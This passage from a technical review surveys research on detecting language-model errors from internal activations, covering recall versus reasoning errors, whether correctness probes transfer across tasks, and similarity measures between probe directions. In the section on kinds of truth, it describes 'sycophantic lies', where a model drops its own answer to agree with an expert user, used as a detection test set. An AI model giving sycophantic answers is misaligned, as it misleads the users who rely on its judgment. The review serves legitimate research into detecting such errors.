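In a long solution, a model can also misstate a fact that it would get right if asked about it separately. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, a different group, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 problems from a reasoning dataset. A much larger model judged each solution and located the faulty step if the answer was wrong. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned it into a separate question and asked Qwen.

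Qwen solved 66.32% of the problems. In another 22.76%, it made a factual error but answered a separate question about that fact correctly. It failed only 3.80% because it didn't know the fact, and 7.12% because a step contradicted its context. When a second large model did the judging, the share of errors on known facts was similar, at 21.00%.

Asking a question again gives the model a second chance, and the reworded question may be easier. The paper doesn't report how often Qwen would have corrected itself if it had repeated the step in its original context, so 22.76% may overstate the effect of the surrounding reasoning. The paper does include separate evidence that context interferes. Adding irrelevant conditions to GSM8K word problems, without changing the answers, reduced Qwen's accuracy from 89.69% to 75.13%.

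Hu and colleagues found a partial remedy that doesn't use activations. They sampled several solutions to each problem, had the model check whether each step agreed with the other solutions, and then trained it further, rewarding the steps that agreed. Errors on known facts fell from 22.76% to 16.90%. This suggests that at least some of these errors vary from one attempt to the next, unlike a false association that the model repeats every time. It is still unknown whether activations would reveal them. A recall detector should miss an error when earlier steps lead the model to retrieve the wrong fact strongly, but should catch one when the model retrieves the right fact only weakly.

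### Familiar words with special meanings

An idiom is a familiar phrase whose usual meaning may be wrong in a particular sentence. Contracts create the same problem with single words. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) describe a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor has to report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when it saw only the clause and correctly when it also saw the definition.

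To control the vocabulary, Wu and Xiao invented terminology for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were made-up words, and some kept their usual meaning. Without definitions, both models made the most errors on questions about common words whose usual meaning no longer applied, fewer on those about made-up words, and the fewest on those about ordinary words. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 44.2%, 25.3% and 14.8% of these questions wrong, respectively, and GPT-6-astra 36.5%, 12.7% and 4.2%.

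Asking DeepSeek the same question repeatedly did not help much in detecting its errors. Its first answer was wrong on 229 of 761 questions, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. For redefined common words, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.557 using either disagreement between samples or the entropy of their votes, and 0.463 using the model's stated confidence. On the other two kinds of word, these signals scored between 0.60 and 0.72.

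A confidence signal can become much more useful when the prompt defines the relevant term. Jev, a model designed to report its own confidence, ranked its errors on the invented vocabulary with an AUROC of 0.643 without definitions and 0.815 with a short explanation of the term. On real contracts, the AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.868. Wu and Xiao caution that the explanation also changes which questions Jev gets wrong. The remaining errors may just be easier to rank, so the comparison doesn't show that the confidence signal itself improved. They didn't repeat the comparison for the DeepSeek signals.

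The results show that a model can be as consistent and confident when it applies the wrong familiar meaning as when it is right, which is how Cheang and colleagues would expect an associated error to look from outside. Because none of these signals comes from activations, the results don't show that a probe would fail too. But a probe would face the same basic obstacle. The answer is wrong only in light of a definition the model hasn't seen, and activations can't contain information that is in neither the prompt nor the model's memory. At best, a probe might recognize the sort of term that documents tend to define. Its failure would therefore be little evidence of whether probes read recall or correctness. A better test would include the definition and look at the remaining errors, since the model would then have the information it needs but still have to apply it.

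### Detecting ignorance

Even if activations mainly reflect recall, a detector of weak recall is useful when a model errs because it doesn't know the answer. Cheang and colleagues classified 84% of LLaMA's errors as this kind, called unassociated. Their prompts included many obscure people, but even among the people with the most page views, about 71% of the errors were unassociated. A detector they trained on a mixture of both kinds of error still reached an AUROC of about 0.8.

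Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reached a similar conclusion by sorting errors differently. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a *semantic illusion* if the model answered some other version of the question correctly, and a *confabulation* if no version produced a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. Methods that used internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions.

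These categories don't match those of Cheang and colleagues. A model that said Obama was born in Chicago no matter how it was asked would be confabulating by this definition, but Cheang and colleagues would class its error as associated. Still, both experiments suggest that internal signals work best when the model can't retrieve the right answer at all.

Errors from ignorance are also the easiest to detect without a probe. Page views alone reached 0.87 for LLaMA. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", the share of errors that counted as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, because the models now expressed uncertainty in at least one version of most of those questions.

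On a compositional task, one missing fact can make the whole answer wrong, so checking recall at each step could prevent some errors. How many it prevents depends on how often missing knowledge is the cause. At the low thinking setting, 39% of Claude's errors on Scientist QA came with at least one wrong answer to a fact question. In the reasoning problems that Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, missing knowledge caused only about 11% of the errors, so even a detector that caught every gap in knowledge would have missed the rest.

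## The case for several signals of differing breadth

A model may have many signals of correctness, some that apply to one kind of task and others that apply to several. A probe trained on trivia would then work on other factual questions but could fail on math, even if the model's activations also predict its math errors. Varied training data would help only if it included something similar to the new task, whereas if the model had a single signal, enough variety of any kind should be sufficient.

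### Transfer between tasks that need similar skills

Orgad and colleagues made an early case for this view with their transfer grid. Its ten datasets include trivia, questions about film casts, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, film reviews and math word problems. The math problems are compositional. In one, John rides 15 miles, Jill rides 5 miles less and Jim goes 20% as far as Jill, so the model has to find Jill's distance before Jim's.

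The output baseline that accounted for most of the apparent transfer was the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens. (A logit is the score a model converts into a token's probability.) On new datasets, the probes beat this baseline mainly within two groups of tasks. The first group was trivia, film casts and HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, and the second was the pronoun puzzles and MNLI. Orgad and colleagues therefore called the signals "skill-specific".

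The researchers could not explain why transfer between trivia and math was asymmetric. The baseline also varies widely between models. On math, it scored 0.71 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.89 for Llama-3-8b-instruct, while probes trained on math scored 0.92 and 0.95. A trivia-trained probe that scored 0.80 on math would therefore look like a success for Mistral and a failure for Llama. Subtracting the baseline is a good way to decide whether a probe is worth using, but a probe can score below the baseline and still detect a shared signal.

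HotpotQA's inclusion in the factual group is limited evidence that a recall-trained detector would work on compositional tasks. Its questions are meant to require more than one fact, but Orgad and colleagues asked them without the supporting articles, so a model could often fail because it didn't know one of the facts. A detector that only picked up weak recall would transfer to these questions just as well.

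Another way to measure what activations contribute is to combine them with output probabilities, as *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations to a strong output-based predictor raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a second task, where the baseline was already nearly perfect, the gains were below 0.005. Activations therefore add some information on the task used for training, but showing that this information transfers would require a similar test on new tasks.

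Transfer is incomplete even among factual questions. Bhandari and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on TriviaQA for Gemma-2-2b-it. It scored 0.81 on held-out TriviaQA questions but 0.65 on PopQA, where two of their three kinds of linear probe did no better than chance.

### Leaving the target out of the training data

Under the one-signal view, a probe trained on many tasks should also work on an unseen one. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Phi 4 Mini. The seven datasets cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and math (GSM8K and SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems). The probes used activations from the end of the model's own answer.

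Probes trained on any one of the three general-knowledge datasets transferred to the other two, while biology and math remained isolated. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh always had a substantially lower AUROC than a probe trained on the seventh. This was true even for the two math datasets, where the training data included the other math dataset, though only as one of six tasks.

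A probe trained on six tasks might just combine their signals badly for the seventh. To check, Azizian and colleagues took the six directions $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_6$ from the other tasks and used labeled examples from the target to find the best weighted sum:

$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i$$

This also did worse than the target's own probe, so the six directions could not fully capture the target's signal. The test is demanding because the probe could adjust only six weights and a constant in a space of 3,584 dimensions. All six probes could still have missed a shared direction. But a more flexible detector, which sent each answer to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than an ordinary linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

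The failure has practical consequences for thresholds. Azizian and colleagues tried to limit the share of wrong answers that a detector would accept on the left-out task to 30%. They compared the probe's default threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses labeled examples to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate, and with a more cautious version designed for multiple tasks:

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
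|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task version | 9% | 23% | 24% |

With the default threshold, the average is close to the target, but in the worst fifth of cases the detector accepted at least 69% of wrong answers. The multi-task version avoided this by also rejecting about three quarters of the right answers. Choosing a better threshold cannot do much for a detector that ranks answers badly.

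Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern across 16 datasets and models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their probes used activations from before the answer. In most cases, a probe's accuracy fell to about chance on a new dataset. The main exceptions were again within factual lookup and within math, where a probe trained on one dataset sometimes did as well on a second dataset as the probe trained on that second dataset.

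Some of these failures are not very informative because the probes were weak. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe was right 75.7% of the time on TriviaQA but only 57.7% on GSM8K, so there was little math signal to find. Cohen and colleagues also judged the model by its most probable next token, which suits one-word facts better than programs or problems that need written work. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 73.7%, and probes transferred better between datasets. How narrow the signals are may therefore depend partly on how a model was trained.

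*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) found that error probes for Gemma 3 did not transfer between medical questions and questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage. Probes trained on medical questions averaged 0.500 on passage questions, and transfer in the other direction averaged 0.489. Weak probes can't explain this, because probes trained and tested on passage questions scored between 0.763 and 0.807, while a baseline that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.543. Adjusting the activations so that the two kinds of question had similar statistics didn't help. Both tasks are ordinary question answering, so a detector can evidently fail to transfer even when the new task is not a long reasoning problem.

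How broad a signal appears to be also depends on which layer is probed. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained probes on six models to detect unanswerable questions rather than model errors. The probes transferred between two math datasets with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between two reading datasets with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. Between math and reading, AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at the layer that worked best within datasets. At another layer, they ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 between math and the reading dataset SQuAD. A researcher who tested only one layer could therefore mistake a shared signal for two separate ones.

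### Why perpendicular directions can still agree

Azizian and colleagues explain the failures geometrically. If each task has its own correctness direction and these directions are orthogonal, a probe for one task measures something irrelevant to the others. They found cosine similarities below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, compared with over 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" overstates the separation. The correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounted for only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

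They also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the activation's numbers as possible. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes' choices of numbers overlapped by less than 15%. This is weaker evidence of separate signals than it looks, because when two numbers carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the other. Two probes can therefore detect the same signal without having any numbers in common.

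In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) give an example of nearly perpendicular directions that transfer. They computed each direction as a difference of means from about fifty questions, in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and used it to choose answers in multiple-choice tests. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions from a science exam (ARC), high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA had pairwise cosine similarities between −0.16 and 0.16. Yet choosing answers to the biology questions with the ARC direction was 20.4 percentage points more accurate than using the model's output probabilities, while the direction from the biology questions themselves gave no improvement.

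Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small number of biology questions available for computing a direction. The small sample would also help explain the low similarity. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so a noisy estimate of a shared direction will look unrelated to a good estimate of it.

Other results in the paper fit separate signals better. The ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose a plausible ending for a passage. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction from TruthfulQA. All these tests used supplied answers. The researchers also used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although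 always picking the best answer would have given 46.7%.

The gains over the output probabilities may also be partly due to a weak baseline. The baseline scored each option separately by its average log-probability, so the model never compared the options. Llama-3.1-8B got only 46% of the ARC questions right this way.

### A better measure of similarity

In Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the main results come from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions. The activations in their datasets vary mostly along fewer than 100 of these. Two probes can point in different directions along the thousands of others without this affecting their scores, but ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally. Ying and colleagues therefore used *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, which gives more weight to the directions along which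 the test data varies:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which gives each number's variance and how the numbers vary together. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 9 and 1, and the probes have directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0, but their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, because both probes give the same weight to the number that varies more.

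Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis cosine similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In one pair, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world even though the ordinary cosine similarity was close to zero. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives a theory of how the measure relates to transfer and reports that the relationship holds in eight further conditions, which vary the model, the layer and the concept probed.

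These results undermine the argument that low cosine similarity means separate signals. But the new measure explains less than an $R^2$ of 0.98 suggests. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a new probe that gives nearly the same scores as the target's own probe will rank the answers about as well. Computing the measure also requires a probe trained on the target task, so no one can use it to predict whether a detector will work on a task without labels.

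### Broad and narrow signals in the same model

Ying and colleagues tested their probes on five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "99 < 100."
- **Fictional:** "Peter Pan can fly."
- **Ethical:** whether a described action is wrong.

Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. They failed on *sycophantic lies*, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user, with AUROCs of about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked science and math questions, then repeated each one with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a case as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and as honest if the user preferred the answer the model had already given.

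The probes also failed on a dataset with instructions to pretend to be dishonest. In this dataset, true statements are labeled as lies because they violate the instruction. A perfect detector of literal truth would get every label backwards, so this failure is little evidence on whether a general truth signal exists.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it performed well on every one, including sycophantic lies. They conclude that broad and narrow truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of them. To separate the two, they repeatedly trained a probe on all domains and removed its direction from the activations. The first direction they removed classified every domain with at least 85% accuracy. After removing the broad directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and were close to chance in the others.

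The broad direction may help detect errors without having much influence on which answers the model chooses. In Llama 8B, the researchers shifted activations while the model compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Shifts along the domain-specific directions raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one by about 5% on average, while shifts along the broad direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions, which resemble the data used to find many of the domain-specific directions.

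A model's training can also change how broad a signal is. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat-trained version. Cohen and colleagues, however, found that instruction training improved transfer between question sets, so the effect on breadth seems to vary with the tasks.

### Joint training and unseen tasks

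Azizian and colleagues concluded that models have multiple "irreconcilable" geometries of truth, while Ying and colleagues found a direction that works in every domain. Their experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven of their tasks, and it did only slightly worse than probes trained on each task separately. Performance dropped sharply when they left the target task out of the training data. Ying and colleagues trained their all-domain probe on examples from every domain, including the sycophantic lies.

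A successful joint probe doesn't even require the tasks to have a signal in common. Suppose an activation has three numbers. On trivia, the first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the others are 0. On math, only the second number varies in this way, and on programming, only the third:

| Probe direction | Trivia | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on trivia: (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
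| Trained on math: (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Trained on both: (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The joint probe gets a perfect AUROC on both of its training tasks by adding two separate signals, but it is no better than guessing on programming. Azizian and colleagues found something similar in real models, where adding the seven separately trained probes together worked about as well as training one probe on everything. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their broad direction might be a sum of narrow ones, which would explain why it has so little useful effect on the model's answers.

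However, a sum of unrelated signals can't explain why probes trained on one kind of truth worked on the other four, so those kinds evidently share something. Azizian and colleagues may have found different results partly because their probes had to detect something different. They used answers that the models had worked out themselves, while Ying and colleagues mostly inserted ready-made true or false statements as the model's response. A truth direction could be broad even if the signals of a model's own mistakes are narrow.

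Seven tasks may also be too few to reveal a general signal. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, but probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly to new tasks. This is the best evidence here that varied training data can make up for having none from the target task. Its relevance to recall and reasoning depends on whether those datasets already included reasoning problems, from which a probe might have learned a reasoning signal.

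The "logical" truths of Ying and colleagues, such as "99 < 100" or the rule that if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* then *a* = *c*, are short statements that a model could recognize as familiar without producing an intermediate result and using it in a later step. Good transfer from facts to these statements is therefore weak evidence that a detector trained on facts would catch a mistake halfway through a word problem. Someone who needs a detector for both facts and reasoning would do better to include labeled reasoning problems in its training data. In the experiments of Azizian and colleagues, doing so reduced accuracy on the other tasks only slightly.

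## Whether transfer fails because of the subject or the number of steps

A trivia question and a math word problem differ in both subject and the number of steps it takes to reach the answer. If a probe trained on trivia fails on word problems, either difference could be the cause. One-step sums help separate the two explanations because they change the subject without adding steps. Counting how many cities on a list are in Germany adds steps to facts that a model could recall one at a time.

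### From trivia to sums and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the correctness direction they had trained on TriviaQA, which predicts success before the model answers, and applied it without retraining to five other sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs over their six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with the ranges for their text-only baseline, also trained on TriviaQA, and for the models' stated confidence:

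| Questions | Trivia-trained direction | Text baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| A notable person's birth year | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| The country that won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| One-step sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
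| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia itself, the text baseline beat the direction in five of the six models. On cities and birth years, the direction beat the baseline in all six, so it must have learned something that transfers better than the wording of trivia questions. On word problems, the direction beat the baseline in only two models, and in the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, it was no better than guessing.

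Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results on sums don't fit their suggestion that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may depend on different internal mechanisms for checking answers. The trivia-trained direction did better on sums than on trivia in five of the six models, and better on sums than on Olympic medals, a pure recall task, in all six. It failed on word problems even though they also contain arithmetic.

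Success on arithmetic is still weak evidence that the direction detects computation errors. Models answer short arithmetic problems largely by combining memorized heuristics, so these problems may be closer to recall than they look. The direction could also be responding to visible difficulty, since 531 × 955 looks harder than 5 + 2. The text baseline doesn't rule this out, because it was trained on trivia questions, which contain little information about which arithmetic problems are hard.

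The choice of layer explains part of the failure on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose each model's layer by performance on trivia, which for Llama 3.3 70B meant layer 76 of 80. Using layer 32 instead raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.979 on sums and from 0.499 to 0.625 on word problems. But even at each model's best layer for word problems, AUROC on them ranged only from 0.55 to 0.68, and finding that layer requires labeled word problems.

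Training on word problems helped more. The researchers turned each direction into a classifier by choosing a threshold on its training data. Classifiers trained on GSM8K were right 65% to 67% of the time on new GSM8K questions, while those trained on TriviaQA were right only 50% of the time. (Always predicting "wrong" would have beaten 50% on the original mix of answers, so these figures presumably give right and wrong answers equal weight.)

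Some of this gap comes from misplaced thresholds. On city questions, for example, the classifier for Ministral 8B was also right only 50% of the time, even though its trivia-trained direction had an AUROC of 0.840. But misplaced thresholds can't explain the poor AUROC on word problems.

Classifiers trained and tested on GSM8K were right almost as often as those trained and tested on TriviaQA, which were right 67% to 75% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the model will solve a word problem, even if part of it is just how hard the problem looks, but the direction trained on trivia captures little of that information.

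### Word problems answered without written steps

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also made the word problems unusually hard by preceding each GSM8K question with three solved examples that contained only the final number. In one, Julie read 12 pages of a 120-page book yesterday and twice as many today, and wants to read half of the remaining pages tomorrow. The answer is 42, and reaching it requires working out that she read 24 pages today and 36 altogether, which leaves 84. A model that follows the example has to do these steps without writing them down.

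The six models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the word problems. One of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, was built to reason at length, but the researchers gave it the same kind of prompt as the others.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how much written reasoning matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same questions twice, once asking for only the answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on four of their 25 tasks was:

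| Task | Llama, answer only | Llama, with reasoning | Qwen, answer only | Qwen, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 2% | 89% |
| Counting objects | 41% | 80% | 49% | 79% |
| StrategyQA | 64% | 75% | 69% | 74% |

The GSM8K accuracies of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are much closer to the answer-only results, so their models probably wrote few or no steps. Their AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60 therefore show that a direction trained on trivia can't reliably predict which word problems a model will solve without written steps. The direction might do better or worse when the model reasons in writing, as people normally have models do on such problems.

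StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions each require several facts, may be a fairer test of transfer to compositional tasks. Both models do reasonably well on it without writing anything before they answer, although guessing would get about half right.

GSM8K may also be a difficult dataset for any detector that runs before the model answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained such probes separately on several math datasets. For both Qwen2.5-Math and gpt-oss-20b, the probes scored lower on GSM8K than on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. A probe can evidently still predict success on problems with more steps, at least when it was trained on the same kind of problem.

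Word problems differ from sums in length, wording and accuracy as well as in the number of steps, so these results can't isolate the effect of step count.

### Adding steps to facts about cities

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied the steps. They looked for truth directions in ready-made statements. Tasks F0 to F5 are all about which countries cities are in, and tasks A1 to A3 are equations with one, two or three operations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tasks differ in where a probe can first separate true statements from false ones:

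| Task | What the model must combine | A true example | Layers where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle |
| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle |
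| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | 2 of these are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | Late |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

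The F0 probe was nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32, while the A1 probe had reached only about 0.65 by layer 12. The F4 and F5 probes also improved late, as in arithmetic, even though they cover the same subject as F0. The depth at which a probe can detect truth therefore depends more on how the model has to use the facts than on their subject.

Results from an early layer can also be misleading about transfer. At layer 12, which the earlier paper *Truth Is Universal* had analyzed, a general truth direction and one that reverses under negation each explained about a third of the truth-related variation in activations. In later layers, the reversing direction weakened and the general one became dominant. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing. They made their main comparisons between tasks at layer 25.

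### The break at three cities

A model can check F3 in the same way as F2, without counting, because "exactly 2" of two cities are in France only if both are. To find out where the difficulty starts, Poulis and colleagues also tried lists of three and four cities. Probes trained and tested on lists of two had an AUROC of about 1.0. Performance dropped at three cities, then changed little up to five, where AUROC was about 0.8. This sudden drop suggests that the main problem is the need to count, since we would expect a steadier decline if it were the number of facts.

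On the city tasks, a probe trained on F0 worked well on F1, F2 and F3, but poorly on F4 and F5. A probe trained on the harder F3 task still scored only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself, so it kept less than a quarter of that probe's margin over chance. In arithmetic, a probe trained on A1 was less accurate on A2 and worse still on A3, and a probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3. Transfer to the harder city tasks was similarly limited in all four models tested, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters.

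Changing the subject impaired transfer less than changing the number of steps. The A1 probe, trained only on equations such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2. A probe could therefore transfer from sums to cities but fail to transfer between two tasks about cities.

This comparison favors the number of steps as the explanation, but it isn't entirely fair because true and false statements are very far apart in the simple city tasks. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation in activations in F0, compared with about 1% in F4, F5 and A1. A rough match to the right direction may be enough to classify F0, while F4 requires a much closer one. Sums may transfer well to simple facts just because simple facts are easy to classify.

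The harder statements are also longer, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge. A useful control would list all five cities but make a claim about only one, such as that the first city listed is in Germany. If the F0 probe worked on those statements and failed on F4, length would be an unlikely explanation for the failure.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

In the experiments above, the model only read each statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested it with the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the truth directions they found with and without this instruction were almost perpendicular. Probes trained without the instruction did much worse on some tasks, especially F3 to F5, when the prompt included it, while the arithmetic probes declined less.

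Retraining with an instruction made the arithmetic probes work better on simple facts. The A1 probe's average on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the A2 probe, which had transferred weakly without an instruction, reached 0.96. But no wording of the instruction made probes trained on simple facts work well on F4 and F5. In the two Gemma models, transfer improved mainly from F3, F4 and F5 to the simpler city tasks, so the effect differs between model families.

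Extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Green table running bright" or "Read the following sentence", keeping "Answer:" at the end. These prompts changed the directions somewhat, but transfer looked about the same as with no instruction. The question without "Answer:" wasn't enough either, since the directions stayed close to those from plain statements. In Llama, the improvement seems to require both a request for a judgment and a cue to give it.

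The instruction may lead the model to prepare a yes-or-no answer, which the probes then detect. If so, the model's activations just before it answers would have something in common for an equation and a fact about Paris, however it reached the answer. This would help a probe only when the model has reached a verdict, which could be why the instruction doesn't help with harder tasks.

The safest approach is to train a detector with the same prompt that the model will receive in use. Otherwise, a failure that seems to be caused by the difference between recall and reasoning could be caused by a difference between the prompts.

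### A failed detector or a failed computation

A truth probe can't detect whether a statement is true if the model never computed that. If Llama can't count five cities while reading a statement, its activations may contain nothing that distinguishes a correct count from an incorrect one. The probe's failure would then not be evidence that recall and reasoning have different truth signals.

This limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a model judges a share $a$ of statements correctly, and does equally well on true and false ones. A probe that read these verdicts perfectly would approve a share $a$ of the true statements and $1-a$ of the false ones, so

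$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + a - (1-a)\bigr) = a$$

If 60% of the model's verdicts are right, a probe that reads them perfectly still scores only 0.60. A probe could score higher if the activations also reflected how strong the evidence for each verdict was, but they would still give it little information. With the "Is the following correct?" prompt, a probe trained and tested on A3 scored 0.59, about what we would expect if the probe worked perfectly and the model was nearly guessing.

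The results of Mehrafarin and Konstas make such guessing plausible. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B, which both papers tested, counted objects correctly only 41% of the time and solved almost none of the multistep arithmetic problems. Those tasks are harder than judging whether a given count or equation is correct, so the percentages don't apply directly here.

A truth signal can weaken because a model hasn't learned a fact, even when the statement requires only that one fact. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested a single truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction reached 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce. It reached 0.792 on pairs from CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of those facts. This drop of about 0.15 is nearly as large as the one between F3 and F4,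 and it involved no extra steps.

Poulis and colleagues reply that truth is readable in F4, since a probe trained on that task scored 0.82, so the F3 probe's failure can't be due to the model's inability to do the task. This is a good reply if the F4 probe detects a verdict, but a probe might score 0.82 without detecting one. If a statement claims that four of the five cities are in Germany when only one is, a vague impression of how many are German would be enough to reject it. The F4 probe could be using that impression, which the F3 probe did not need in training. The reply also doesn't help with A3, where the task's own probe scored poorly with the correctness question.

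The objection has less force against error detectors. A truth probe works only if the model has worked out whether a statement is true, whereas an error detector should flag an error exactly when the model hasn't worked out the answer. In the experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, most attempts at word problems failed, and directions trained on those problems partly predicted which attempts would fail. The trivia-trained direction's poor performance is therefore at least partly a failure of the detector. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, though, and no detector could predict those before the model answers.

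### Controls that would separate them

For truth probes, the most useful addition would be the model's own verdict on every statement, given without written reasoning. Poulis and colleagues did not analyze their models' outputs. Together with a probe trained on the harder task, the verdicts would distinguish four explanations for a recall-trained probe that scores near chance:

| Model's verdicts | Probe trained on the harder task | Likely explanation |
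|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Works well | The recall-trained probe failed to transfer |
| Near chance | Near chance | The model failed to compute the answer |
| Mostly right | Near chance | The verdict is at another token or layer, or is not linear |
| Near chance | Works well | The probe uses a surface cue, or information the model doesn't use |

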